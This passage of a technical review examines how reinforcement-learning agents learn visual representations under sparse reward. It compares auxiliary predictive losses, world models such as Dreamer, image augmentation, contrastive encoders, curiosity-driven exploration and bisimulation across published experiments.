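Jaderberg and colleagues started from A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update one shared network. Each frame goes through a convolutional encoder and then an LSTM, a layer that carries a memory of earlier frames. A policy head and a value head read the LSTM's output. Both learn from the next 20 rewards plus the value estimate for the state that follows:

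$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{19} r_{t+20} + \gamma^{20} V(s_{t+20})$$

A3C also gets a small bonus for keeping its policy random, which stops it from settling on one action too early. UNREAL adds three tasks to this agent and trains them on the agent's last 2,000 steps of play.

The first auxiliary task, pixel control, divides the middle of the screen into 400 cells of 4 by 4 pixels. For each cell, the network uses Q-learning to learn a separate policy, which is rewarded for how much the cell's pixels change from one frame to the next. The agent never acts on these policies, which serve only to send gradients back through the LSTM and the encoder.

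In reward prediction, the network takes three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples end in a nonzero reward, even if the agent gets one only every 1,000 steps in play. Nothing else uses the predictor's output, so the skewed sample doesn't bias the policy or the value estimates.

Value replay simply repeats the ordinary value training on stored steps. The full loss is

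$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}}$$

where $c$ runs over the cells and VR, PC and RP stand for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game. Its mean score was 87% of a human expert's, compared with 54% for A3C, and on average it reached A3C's best score in a tenth of the steps. They describe the improvement as more than double, which is true of the medians (92% and 45%) but not the means. The scores come from the best three of 50 hyperparameter settings for each agent, and UNREAL was less sensitive to those settings. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL beat the previous best agents with a mean of 880% of human performance and a median of 250%. The mean is so much higher because UNREAL scored very high on some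 games.

### What UNREAL's gains came from

Reward prediction and value replay both use the real reward, and each improved on A3C, so part of UNREAL's gain came from learning more from rewards the agent had already received. This can't help before the first reward. It also helps less when rewards are far apart, because the replay buffer holds only 2,000 steps, or about two minutes of Labyrinth, and may contain no rewarded steps to sample more often.

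Only pixel control is independent of the task's reward. Its targets come from the observations, and the network has to estimate how much each patch of the screen could change over the coming steps, so the task is predictive in a broad sense. But the network learns this the way it learns values, from bootstrapped targets, with 400 artificial rewards that are rarely all zero. The success of pixel control suggests that reinforcement learning can train an encoder well when reward is plentiful. If so, the problem in sparse tasks is the shortage of reward, not the type of loss.

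Jaderberg and colleagues also compared pixel control with more conventional predictive losses on three maze levels, retuning each method for each level. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting the next change, which worked better than reconstructing the picture. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C. They suggest that it made the encoder focus too much on irrelevant parts of the picture, since rewarding objects are rarely visible. *DeepMDP* (2019) similarly argues that modelling Atari frames accurately forces the encoder to keep information irrelevant to the task.

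Labyrinth's rewards are not very sparse either. In the randomly generated mazes, an apple is worth 1 and the goal 10, and an agent that reaches the goal starts again and can return to it until time runs out. Other levels reward collecting fruit or tagging opponents. A3C's 54% shows that the reward gradient alone worked on many of these levels. On one fruit-gathering level, however, A3C learned nothing, so Jaderberg and colleagues could not calculate a speed-up there.

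### Pretraining on random play

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh, Argus and Darrell tried simpler losses on six Atari games. They recorded 100,000 steps of random play in each game and trained an encoder on them, then trained the whole agent on reward as usual. In one task, the network had to identify the action taken between frames, and in another, it had to detect a frame swapped in from a different moment. They also tried reward prediction and two kinds of reconstruction.

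Pretraining mostly sped up learning without raising final scores much. On average, pretrained agents reached 95% of the best score 1.4 times as fast. Combining the action, swapped-frame and reward tasks made learning 2.7 times as efficient over the first 10 million updates, but only 1.3 times as efficient over all 60 million. Pretraining on a single task was less reliable. Agents pretrained only to spot swapped frames ended with 37% of the normal score in Breakout, and agents pretrained on one of the reconstruction losses ended with 51% in BeamRider. In Pong, every task worked better when training on it continued alongside reward learning. The researchers' explanation is that as the policy changes, what the agent sees soon stops resembling random play.

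In another experiment, an agent trained only on reward was trained again after its policy and value heads were destroyed. It recovered far faster than it had first learned, so most of the original training time must have gone into learning features. This supports the idea that features are the bottleneck, but it also shows that reward can eventually produce good ones.

To find out what those features contained, the researchers froze them and trained new decoders for the auxiliary tasks. In Q*bert, the decoder for spotting swapped frames reached only 33% of the accuracy of a network trained fully on that task, so it was right at most a third of the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. In Pong the figure was 91%, and in Breakout 117%. Reward alone had apparently taught the network a lot about which frames belong together in some games and almost nothing in others. None of the six games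 tests sparse reward severely, since even random play earns or loses some points in all of them.

### Predicting several steps ahead

The clearest evidence for a predictive auxiliary loss comes from Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*. Their agent, SPR, adds self-prediction to Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that combines several improvements. A transition model takes the current latent state and the agent's next actions and predicts the latent states up to five steps ahead. The loss rewards predictions $\hat y$ that point in the same direction as the true targets $\tilde y$:

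$$L_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos(\tilde y_{t+k},\, \hat y_{t+k})$$

The transition model is an explicit world model, but SPR never plans with it.

The test was Atari 100k, in which an agent gets about two hours of play on each of 26 games. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is an expert human. All versions also use image augmentation, training on randomly shifted and recoloured copies of each frame.

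| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, five steps ahead | 0.415 | 0.704 |
| SPR, one step ahead | 0.301 | 0.570 |
| SPR, no prediction over time | 0.271 | 0.507 |
| Rainbow without SPR's loss | 0.346 | 0.480 |
| SPR with an ordinary squared error | 0.040 | 0.047 |

Predicting several steps ahead clearly helped, as it did when van den Oord and colleagues trained on speech. Predicting one step ahead beat Rainbow on the mean score but not on the median, so whether it helped at all depends on the measure. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determine the median. The squared-error version did little better than random play, which they attribute to collapse. Removing the stop-gradient lowered SPR's median to 0.278.

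The reward may have helped the predictive loss too. With augmentation, SPR worked best with a plain stop-gradient and no slow-moving copy of the encoder, although a similar method for learning from still images does very badly without a slow copy. Schwarzer and colleagues think this is because the Q-learning loss provided another gradient that discourages collapse. If so, an agent would get little of this protection before its first reward, when it needs it most. Atari 100k can't test this properly, because rewards are rare in only a few of its games and it leaves out Montezuma's Revenge.

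### When self-prediction helps

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, asked why self-prediction often beats observation prediction in practice, even though theory suggests that predicting observations should give better features. They attribute the mismatch to earlier theory analyzing each loss alone, so they add temporal-difference learning to each loss in a linear network with room for only a few features. With self-prediction, training can still come to rest at features that represent the values exactly. This is impossible with observation prediction if the reward depends on patterns outside the few that best predict observations, and the network then has to compromise between the two losses.

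The experiments used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs of each agent. As an auxiliary loss, self-prediction did better than observation prediction in three of the five games, and neither made the agent perform worse than one trained on reward alone. When a stop-gradient kept the value loss from training the encoder, observation prediction did clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn anything useful in several games.

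Seaquest, which has the sparsest reward of the five games, was the exception. Training the encoder on observation prediction alone worked much better there than combining it with the value loss, and about as well as using self-prediction as an auxiliary loss. Letting the reward gradient into the encoder therefore did harm in Seaquest, at least when combined with observation prediction. This is the best evidence from these experiments for the weak-gradients claim, but it comes from one small game, and the result surprised Voelcker and colleagues.

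Other comparisons are just as uneven. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that pixel control, reward prediction and next-state prediction have brought large gains in some cases and marginal ones in others. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found self-prediction crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that self-prediction helps the value network retain information when the reward is uninformative. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), an agent with both self-prediction and observation prediction beat versions with only one of them on a dog, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The researchers chose those three tasks for closer study because the combination had won there, so this result doesn't show how often it wins.

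### Image augmentation as a rival explanation

Image augmentation alone can produce many of the gains that people have credited to auxiliary losses. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) trained agents from pixels on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks with simulated bodies. With an ordinary reward-based method, larger encoders did worse than small ones, which suggests that the larger ones were overfitting to a small amount of experience. When Kostrikov and colleagues padded each stored image by 4 pixels on every side and cropped it back to its original size at a random position, large and small encoders did about equally well.

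Their full agent, DrQ, also averages its value estimates over two shifted copies of each picture. They compared it with CURL, which adds a contrastive loss, and with SAC-AE, which adds reconstruction. After 100,000 steps of the Walker Walk task, DrQ scored 612, CURL 344 and SAC-AE 395. DrQ beat CURL on all six tasks in this comparison, although by 500,000 steps its lead on Walker Walk had shrunk to 921 to 906. Schwarzer and colleagues cite separate work suggesting that most of CURL's benefit also came from augmentation.

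Randomly shifting the image builds in the designer's knowledge that moving the whole picture a few pixels shouldn't change its value. The shift adds no information about what an action does, and the encoder still learns only from reward. DrQ therefore shows that a reward gradient can train an encoder from raw pixels quite quickly if something prevents overfitting. But Kostrikov and colleagues left some sparse-reward tasks out of their larger comparison because their base method needed changes to handle them. The older, reconstruction-based Dreamer beat DrQ on three of the 15 remaining tasks, including the sparse version of Cartpole Swingup.

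Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, ran a much broader test, comparing 19 auxiliary losses on six Control Suite tasks with the same amount of data for every agent. None of the 19 beat DrQ, and 11 failed to beat the same agent with augmentation and no auxiliary loss. Some did worse than an agent with neither augmentation nor an auxiliary loss. A mixture of losses chosen by evolutionary search didn't beat DrQ either. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, augmentation alone again did best, and agents without augmentation failed to learn.

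On seven Atari games, in contrast, augmentation made a Rainbow agent worse, and the only auxiliary loss that clearly helped was reconstruction, the same kind of loss that had lowered final scores in Labyrinth. Li and colleagues conclude that no single loss or augmentation works everywhere. Their results are evidence against the losses they tried, but none of those losses predicted more than one step ahead, and SPR's clearest gain came from predicting further ahead. Schwarzer and colleagues had also controlled for augmentation. Their Rainbow agent with augmentation had a median of 0.346, so self-prediction over five steps added 0.069, a smaller gain than a comparison with older agents suggests.

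### Capacity loss as a rival explanation

An auxiliary loss might also help by keeping the network able to learn. Lyle and colleagues tested this ability in Atari agents by saving each network at different points in training, then training each saved copy for 50,000 steps to match the outputs of a random network. In most games, copies from later in training did somewhat worse. Under sparse reward, the features can also collapse.

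This could explain why predicting random rewards helped in Montezuma's Revenge, and Lyle and Rowland had earlier found the method promising specifically for sparse-reward games. But using random rewards doesn't cleanly rule out world modelling, because the rewards depend on what is on the screen. To predict their long-run totals, the network has to learn something about which screens follow which. Voelcker and colleagues point out that, in linear theory, random rewards could produce features very similar to those from self-prediction.

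A better control is InFeR, the loss Lyle and colleagues used to keep some of the network's outputs near their initial values. It contains no information about the environment, yet it improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge without any special exploration method. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), adds that random rewards can harm performance when real rewards are dense, because the two sets of predictions interfere with each other.

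Capacity doesn't fully explain performance, since Lyle and colleagues found that some agents with high feature rank still did badly. But crediting prediction for a better score in a sparse-reward game requires comparing it with something like InFeR. For example, *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) removed the loss for predicting future frames from an agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge with an exploration bonus, and the average score over five runs fell to 551.5. The loss may have taught the agent how the game works, or it may only have kept the encoder from collapsing. The result is also very noisy. The paper gives a standard error of 618.4, which is impossible for five nonnegative scores with that average, so the figure is probably the standard deviation.

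### A world model and a critic under a terminal reward

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use prediction differently in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, where the reward comes only at the end of a task. They trained language-model agents on household tasks and science experiments in text-based environments. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it finishes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. If it has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet but forgets to clean it, it can't tell from the 0 which step was wrong.

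Gao and colleagues start from PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that trains a critic, a value function that here estimates the agent's chance of eventually succeeding. They add an explicit world model, which learns from the agent's own experience to predict the text that follows an action. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, and the agent carries out the first. The world model predicts the result of each distinct proposal, and the critic estimates the value of each predicted result. The policy then learns to favour the proposals with higher values, and the average value serves as an extra training target for the critic. Because the critic makes mistakes, the method gives these signals more weight when similar comparisons have matched real outcomes earlier in training.

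They first checked each part with a fixed policy on the household tasks, by letting the agent choose among four proposed actions:

| How the agent chose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic's value, next text predicted by the untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic's value, next text predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value, real next text | 70.4% |

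The critic was unreliable when its values for two actions were close. Among 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, it gave the better action the higher value 57% of the time, rising to 71% for the quarter of pairs where its values differed most. One round of training on the critic's preferred actions, with no further task reward, still raised the policy's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same training with majority-vote labels left it at 56.9%.

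In full training, the method raised success on the household tasks from PPO's 63.5% to 87.5%, with about the same number of real steps. On the harder science tasks, it raised success from 39.3% to 52.9%. The best of the other improvements to PPO matched it on the household tasks but scored 6.5 points lower on the science tasks. The agent doesn't need the world model after training.

This is good evidence that knowledge from prediction can make up for a sparse reward. That knowledge doesn't shape the policy's features, because the world model has its own trained weights and affects the policy only through the critic's values. Gao and colleagues' method needs both the world model and the critic, because a predicted observation doesn't by itself show whether success has become more likely, and the critic learns that mainly from real rewards.

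Their agents also started with a lot of knowledge, because all the networks began as the same pretrained language model with 4 billion weights. In the table, about half of the gain from predicted text appeared before the world model had any training. The policy in those checks succeeded more than half the time, so each final reward carried almost one bit of information. An agent that starts from random weights in a maze has neither a pretrained world model nor a critic that has been trained on any successes.

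## Experiments that cut the reward gradient

Researchers can separate what an encoder learns from prediction and from reward by blocking the reward gradient with a stop-gradient. They can also cut the predictive gradient, so that the encoder learns from reward alone. The largest experiments to try both used Dreamer.

### How Dreamer works and where its gradients go

The second version, DreamerV2, comes from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. It consists of a world model, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses moves. The world model's latent state has a recurrent part $h_t$, which carries memory, and a sampled part $z_t$, which describes the present moment:

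$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The encoder computes $z_t$ from the memory and the current picture $x_t$, and the transition predictor computes a prediction $\hat z_t$ from the memory alone. Dreamer can therefore feed $\hat z_t$ back in and run the model forward for many steps without new pictures, which makes the model an explicit world model.

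Three more networks read the latent state and predict the picture, the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues ($c_t$). The full loss is

$$L = \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big]$$

The KL term measures how far the transition predictor's predicted latent state is from the one the encoder computes using the image. It mostly trains the predictor, but it also makes the latent states slightly easier to predict.

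The critic and actor learn from imagined play. Starting from a latent state in the agent's stored experience, the actor picks moves and the world model imagines the next 15 steps, including the rewards. The critic's target mixes those predicted rewards with its own later estimates:

$$V^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \hat\gamma_t \big[(1-\lambda)\, v(\hat z_{t+1}) + \lambda V^\lambda_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $\hat\gamma_t$ is the discount factor, reduced if the model predicts that the episode will end. Over one Atari run, the policy learns from 468 billion imagined states, compared with 50 million real inputs. The agent uses the world model for planning only during training. In the actual game, the actor chooses each move directly, without first searching through imagined states.

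DreamerV2 holds the world model fixed while the actor and critic train, so their gradients never reach the encoder. The encoder receives a reward gradient only from predicting the current step's reward. A stop-gradient in front of the reward predictor therefore removes all reward signal from the encoder's training, while the predictor still learns. A stop-gradient in front of the decoder likewise keeps the image reconstruction loss from training the encoder.

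### The cuts on 55 Atari games

Hafner and colleagues tried both cuts on 55 Atari games. They counted two scores as tied if they were within 5% of each other.

| Cut | Games that improved | Games that got worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image gradients | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| No reward gradients | 15 | 22 | 18 |

The overall scores follow the same pattern. A score of 1 is the level of a professional player in the first two columns and the human world record in the last column, where scores above the record count as 1.

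| Agent | Median | Mean | Mean against the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| No reward gradients | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| No image gradients | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The agent learned almost nothing without image gradients but did about as well as before without reward gradients. If cutting the reward gradients made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would still occur by chance about a third of the time. Only the mean suggests real damage. It fell by almost half, but Hafner and colleagues warn that a few games dominate it because the professional played them badly. The mean of 11.33 is also a little suspicious because it is identical to the one they report for a later version of the agent, whose other scores are all different.

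They conclude that DreamerV2 learns general representations from images alone, and suggest that features not tied to past rewards may generalise better. I trust the finding that prediction is enough more than the finding that reward is useless, for three reasons.

The image loss sums errors over 4,096 pixels, while the reward loss is a single squared error, so the reward gradient was probably too small for its removal to change much.

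The version without image gradients also gives reward an unusually weak role. Its encoder learns to predict the reward of the current step, which is usually zero, and receives no gradient from the value estimates that spread a reward back over earlier steps. On the same 55 games, the older agents DQN and Rainbow reached medians of 0.65 and 1.47 with encoders trained only by Q-learning. Evidently, reward can train a good Atari encoder through Q-learning but not through Dreamer's reward predictor.

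The last reason is that the failed version was still trained to make its latent state predict reward and its own future, which in theory is enough. Ni and colleagues proved that a latent state that predicts both perfectly is sufficient for optimal control, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce one, and here it evidently didn't. The same thing happened to Dreamer-CDP in Crafter without its latent-prediction loss.

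Reconstruction has its own blind spots. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, perhaps because the ball is a single pixel.

### DreamerV3 and the Minecraft diamonds

The third version of Dreamer allows a fairer test because its encoder can learn more from reward. Its critic also trains on stored real episodes, and the gradients from predicting values can shape the latent state. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) cut either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients on 14 tasks. Performance again depended mostly on reconstruction, but the reward and value gradients improved it further on some tasks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports the same experiment and suggests pretraining future versions of Dreamer on data without rewards.

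DreamerV3 is best known for finding diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. In an episode of up to 36,000 steps (30 minutes), the agent can earn at most 12 rewards of +1, one for first obtaining each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. It also gets +0.01 for each heart of health it gains and -0.01 for each it loses. Breaking a block normally means holding a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy choosing among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about $10^{-560}$, so the researchers made blocks break faster.

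In all ten runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. At the end of training, it found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes. Scientific American (2025) reports Hafner's estimate that the agent needs about nine days of continuous play to find one, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes.

IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, three agents without a world model, never found a diamond, but some of them got as far as the iron pickaxe, the last item before it. Their average returns were 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 9.1 for Dreamer. Reward alone had therefore taught them a good deal about Minecraft. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the predictive loss, because Dreamer differs from these agents in its architecture and in learning from imagined play.

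Cutting the gradients in Minecraft would be the obvious test, but neither version of the paper describes such a run or names the 14 tasks in its text. Collecting diamonds in Minecraft shows that an agent with a reconstruction loss can succeed under a very sparse reward, but it doesn't show whether the agent needed that loss or the reward gradient.

### Encoders that reward never trains

Several agents not built on Dreamer train the encoder without the reward gradient from the start. An early example is Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent.

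Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) cut the reward gradient in a side experiment in *CURL*. The encoder normally learns from both the critic's gradient and a contrastive loss, which trains it to match two random crops of the same short stack of frames and to tell them apart from crops of other stacks. When they stopped the critic's gradient before the convolutional layers, the agent still learned near-optimal behaviour on most of the simulated control tasks they tested, but it did much worse at making a cheetah run.

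The cheetah task may be hard because the images don't contain enough information about the cheetah's state. Srinivas and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the position and speed of each body from three frames, and its errors were larger for the cheetah than for easier tasks. But its errors were also larger for the walker, where the detached encoder did fine. Another possible cause is the loss, which compares two views of the same moment and doesn't require predicting what comes next.

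*Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), a loss that uses neither rewards nor actions. It trains the encoder to pick out the observation that came a few steps later from a batch of decoys. With the encoder fully detached from reward, agents matched or beat ordinary training on all six simulated-body tasks, although the cheetah task needed twice as many encoder updates. In a sparse-reward task, where the agent earns reward only after swinging a pole upright, the agent with the detached encoder learned much faster.

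The most telling case is a laser-tag game in DeepMind Lab, where an untrained agent often sees its opponents but hardly ever tags one. An agent trained only on reward stayed at an average score of zero. An agent with an ATC encoder improved, although reward still trained its policy. Once the encoder could recognise an opponent, a few lucky tags were apparently enough to learn from. This supports the weak-gradients claim more directly than any of the Atari results, at least for visual features.

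In a maze where the goal rarely comes into view, ATC did slightly worse than ordinary training until Stooke and colleagues made it train more often on scenes followed by reward. They sampled each scene with a probability proportional to

$$1 + \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t\, |r_t|$$

and the detached encoder then beat ordinary training. No reward gradient reached the encoder, but reward now determined which pictures it learned from.

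Detached encoders did less well on Atari, where they matched ordinary training in five of eight games but were clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. In Breakout, a weak ATC encoder distinguished frames mainly by the paddle's position and made little use of the ball. Taking decoys from neighbouring moments, when the paddle has barely moved, helped a lot. Adding ATC to a reward-trained encoder also improved performance in both games, so the two gradients can complement each other.

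Stooke and colleagues also pretrained encoders on recorded play, then froze them. Agents with frozen ATC encoders matched or beat ordinary training on all four simulated-body tasks and in three of four Atari games. An encoder trained on four of the simulated-body environments also worked in four others it was not trained on, and the sparse-reward tasks benefited most. However, an encoder's performance on the contrastive test was a poor predictor of how well the agent would play.

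In both CURL and ATC, the stop-gradient shields only the convolutional layers from reward gradients, so reward still trains everything above them. In DeepMind Lab, that includes the LSTM, which has to remember which corridors the agent has already tried. The results therefore show that an agent can learn visual features without reward, but any map of the maze could still have come from reward. In Dreamer, reward gradients don't reach the memory either, because it is part of the world model.

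### Reward still chooses the data

A stop-gradient leaves another route open. Let $\ell(x)$ be the predictive loss on a situation $x$, and $d_\pi(x)$ how often the agent's policy $\pi$ gets into that situation. The encoder then follows the gradient

$$\nabla L = \sum_x d_\pi(x)\, \nabla \ell(x)$$

Cutting the reward gradient removes reward from $\ell$ but not from $d_\pi$, because reward still trains the policy.

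Suppose the textbook maze agent has learned its route and spends 95% of its time on those 15 squares and the other 5% evenly across the remaining 32. Each square on the route then gets about 40 times as much training as each square off it. An encoder with limited capacity will describe the route in detail and the rest of the maze poorly, as it would if it had been trained to favor the route. Reward also changes what the agent has to predict, because the transition table behind self-prediction depends on the current policy.

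Most of the experiments above have this problem:

| Encoder | Who collected its training data |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 without reward gradients | The agent's own reward-trained policy |
| CURL and ATC, detached | The agent's own reward-trained policy |
| ATC, frozen | Other agents, partly trained on reward |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's driver | A random policy |

Even with the reward gradient cut, reward still affects which data the agent collects, and this problem is probably worst in Minecraft. To model what happens when a pickaxe hits iron ore, Dreamer needs images of that event, which it gets because earlier rewards led it to make a stone pickaxe. An agent that wandered at random could train with the same losses and hardly ever see iron.

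The data an agent trains on affects its results. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) improved a world-model agent by giving it an internal reward for exploring and by replaying some experiences more often than others (prioritised replay). Hafner and colleagues also found that prioritised replay helped Dreamer, but left it out for simplicity.

### Taking reward out of the data as well

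Random play is the simplest way to collect data without reward, and it was enough for Ha and Schmidhuber's racing game. They expected harder tasks to need several rounds in which the improved agent collects new data, so reward would influence the data again. Stooke and colleagues pretrained Atari encoders on 100,000 steps of random play, which helped in several games, including Space Invaders. Because reward then trained those encoders further, the experiment shows that reward-free data is useful but doesn't show that it is sufficient.

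Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues presented in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), replaces random play with curiosity. The agent has a Dreamer-style world model and a group of $K$ extra networks that each predict the features of the next picture. It rewards itself for going where their predictions $\mu_k$ disagree:

$$r^{\text{explore}} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mu_k - \bar\mu \rVert^2$$

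where $\bar\mu$ is their average. Disagreement works better than plain prediction error when part of the world is random. A television showing static always produces large errors, but with enough data the networks all predict the same average grey, and the agent loses interest.

The researchers revealed the task only after this exploration. They used its reward function to label the experience the agent had already collected, then trained a policy entirely inside the world model. On tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, the resulting agents performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had the reward from the start. The task's reward had influenced neither the gradients that trained the world model nor the data it was trained on. This strongly supports the predictive-construction claim for explicit world models in environments of this size.

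Curiosity is itself a reward, and reinforcement learning uses it to train the exploring policy. But the agent computes this reward from its own predictions, and it is rarely zero early in training, so it doesn't have the problems of a sparse reward.

Without some such drive to explore, an agent may never collect the data its world model needs. In the Deep Sea test, only one exact sequence of moves reaches the reward. DreamerV3 scored 0.00 on it in tests by Hafner and colleagues, while Bootstrapped DQN, an agent designed for exploration that has no world model, scored 1.00. DreamerV3 had the same predictive losses as in Minecraft, but Deep Sea has no series of smaller rewards leading to the big one.

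In larger environments, it also matters how closely the data matches the task. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021) presents SGI, which trains an Atari encoder on recorded play without rewards. SGI combines self-prediction with two other tasks: working out which action led from one state to another, and reaching goals picked from the recordings. The agent then gets two hours of play with reward. SGI did best with a large network and varied recordings that resembled good play. Such recordings usually come from people or agents who were already trying to score. The same may be true of the recordings used in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, where Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 to get Minecraft diamonds purely from recorded data.

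## Tests with distracting visual detail

The simulated bodies in many of these experiments move in front of a plain, unchanging background. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, point out that every change in such a picture reflects something relevant to the task. An agent that learns to predict the whole picture therefore learns little that it doesn't need. Adding irrelevant moving detail removes this advantage. Reconstruction does very badly on such tests, and results depend heavily on whether the encoder gets a training signal about which details to keep.

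### A moving video and a one-pixel ball

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, first against a plain background and then with a video playing behind it. They used world models of half, normal and double size. Against the plain background, size hardly mattered, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the cheetah. With the video, all three did much worse, though the bigger models did better than the smaller ones. The cheetah was the same in both tests, so the video, which covers far more pixels than the cheetah, must have been using up capacity.

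Video Pinball has the opposite problem, because the ball is too small. DreamerV2 receives the game as 64 by 64 pixel images in which the ball takes up one pixel, so a reconstruction without the ball gets only about 0.02% of the picture wrong. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is why DreamerV2 scored only 41,860, compared with 466,895 for Rainbow and 16,257 for random play. They didn't test this explanation, and it is probably incomplete, since DreamerV2 beat Rainbow in Breakout (312 to 120), where the ball is also tiny. But Rainbow's encoder learns only from reward, so Q-learning can evidently handle a detail this small when rewards are frequent.

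### How far agents fall

In the natural-video test, researchers replace the background of a control task with real video clips, usually of cars driving, and use different clips for training and testing. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) ran DreamerV3 on 20 such tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. DreamerV3 averaged 83.6, compared with 739.6 on plain backgrounds and 47.9 for random actions. On a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, its score fell from 957 to 28. Its reconstructions contained details of the background but not the robot's body.

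Besides playing videos in the background, the Distracting Control Suite changes the colours of objects and moves the camera. Stone and colleagues tested agents that have no reconstruction loss, and only the critic's reward-based loss trains their encoders. These agents also did badly. The one that scored best on plain backgrounds, which trains on randomly cropped images, fell from 836 to 270 at the easy setting and to 89 at the medium one. At the medium setting, agents barely beat a "blind" agent whose camera pointed away from the scene.

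Distraction therefore hurts a reward-trained encoder too, but the three kinds did very different amounts of damage. With eight background videos and no other changes, the same agent kept 81% of its score. Moving only the camera left it with 45%, and all three distractions together left 11%. Background video, which ruins Dreamer's performance, was the mildest of the three for this agent. The comparison is loose because Dreamer faced unseen clips, and Stone and colleagues found that their agents generalised poorly to new backgrounds. In *DreamerPro*, Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) also thought the suite's backgrounds looked easier than the driving clips.

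### Bisimulation

One remedy is to let reward determine which differences between pictures count. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. The bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance:

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\,d\big)\Big]$$

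Here $c$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $W$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Because $W$ depends on $d$, the definition is recursive. Two states are far apart if they earn different rewards now or lead to states that are far apart.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use this idea to train an encoder. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes random pairs of situations from the agent's experience and minimises

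$$L_{\text{DBC}} = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $\hat P$ is a learned transition model, $W_2$ is a version of $W$ that is easy to compute for its predictions, and the bars mark stop-gradients. Suppose an agent always moves right along the four-square corridor, where the only reward is 1 for moving right out of square 4. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss is zero when squares 3 and 4 are 1.95 apart, squares 2 and 3 are 1.85 apart, and squares 1 and 2 are 1.76 apart. Two pictures of the same square with different floor colours should be at distance 0.

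DBC is not a pure reward method, though. A self-prediction loss trains both its transition model and its encoder, and the critic's gradient also updates the encoder.

Zhang and colleagues prove that merging states within a bisimulation distance of $\epsilon$ changes the optimal values by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

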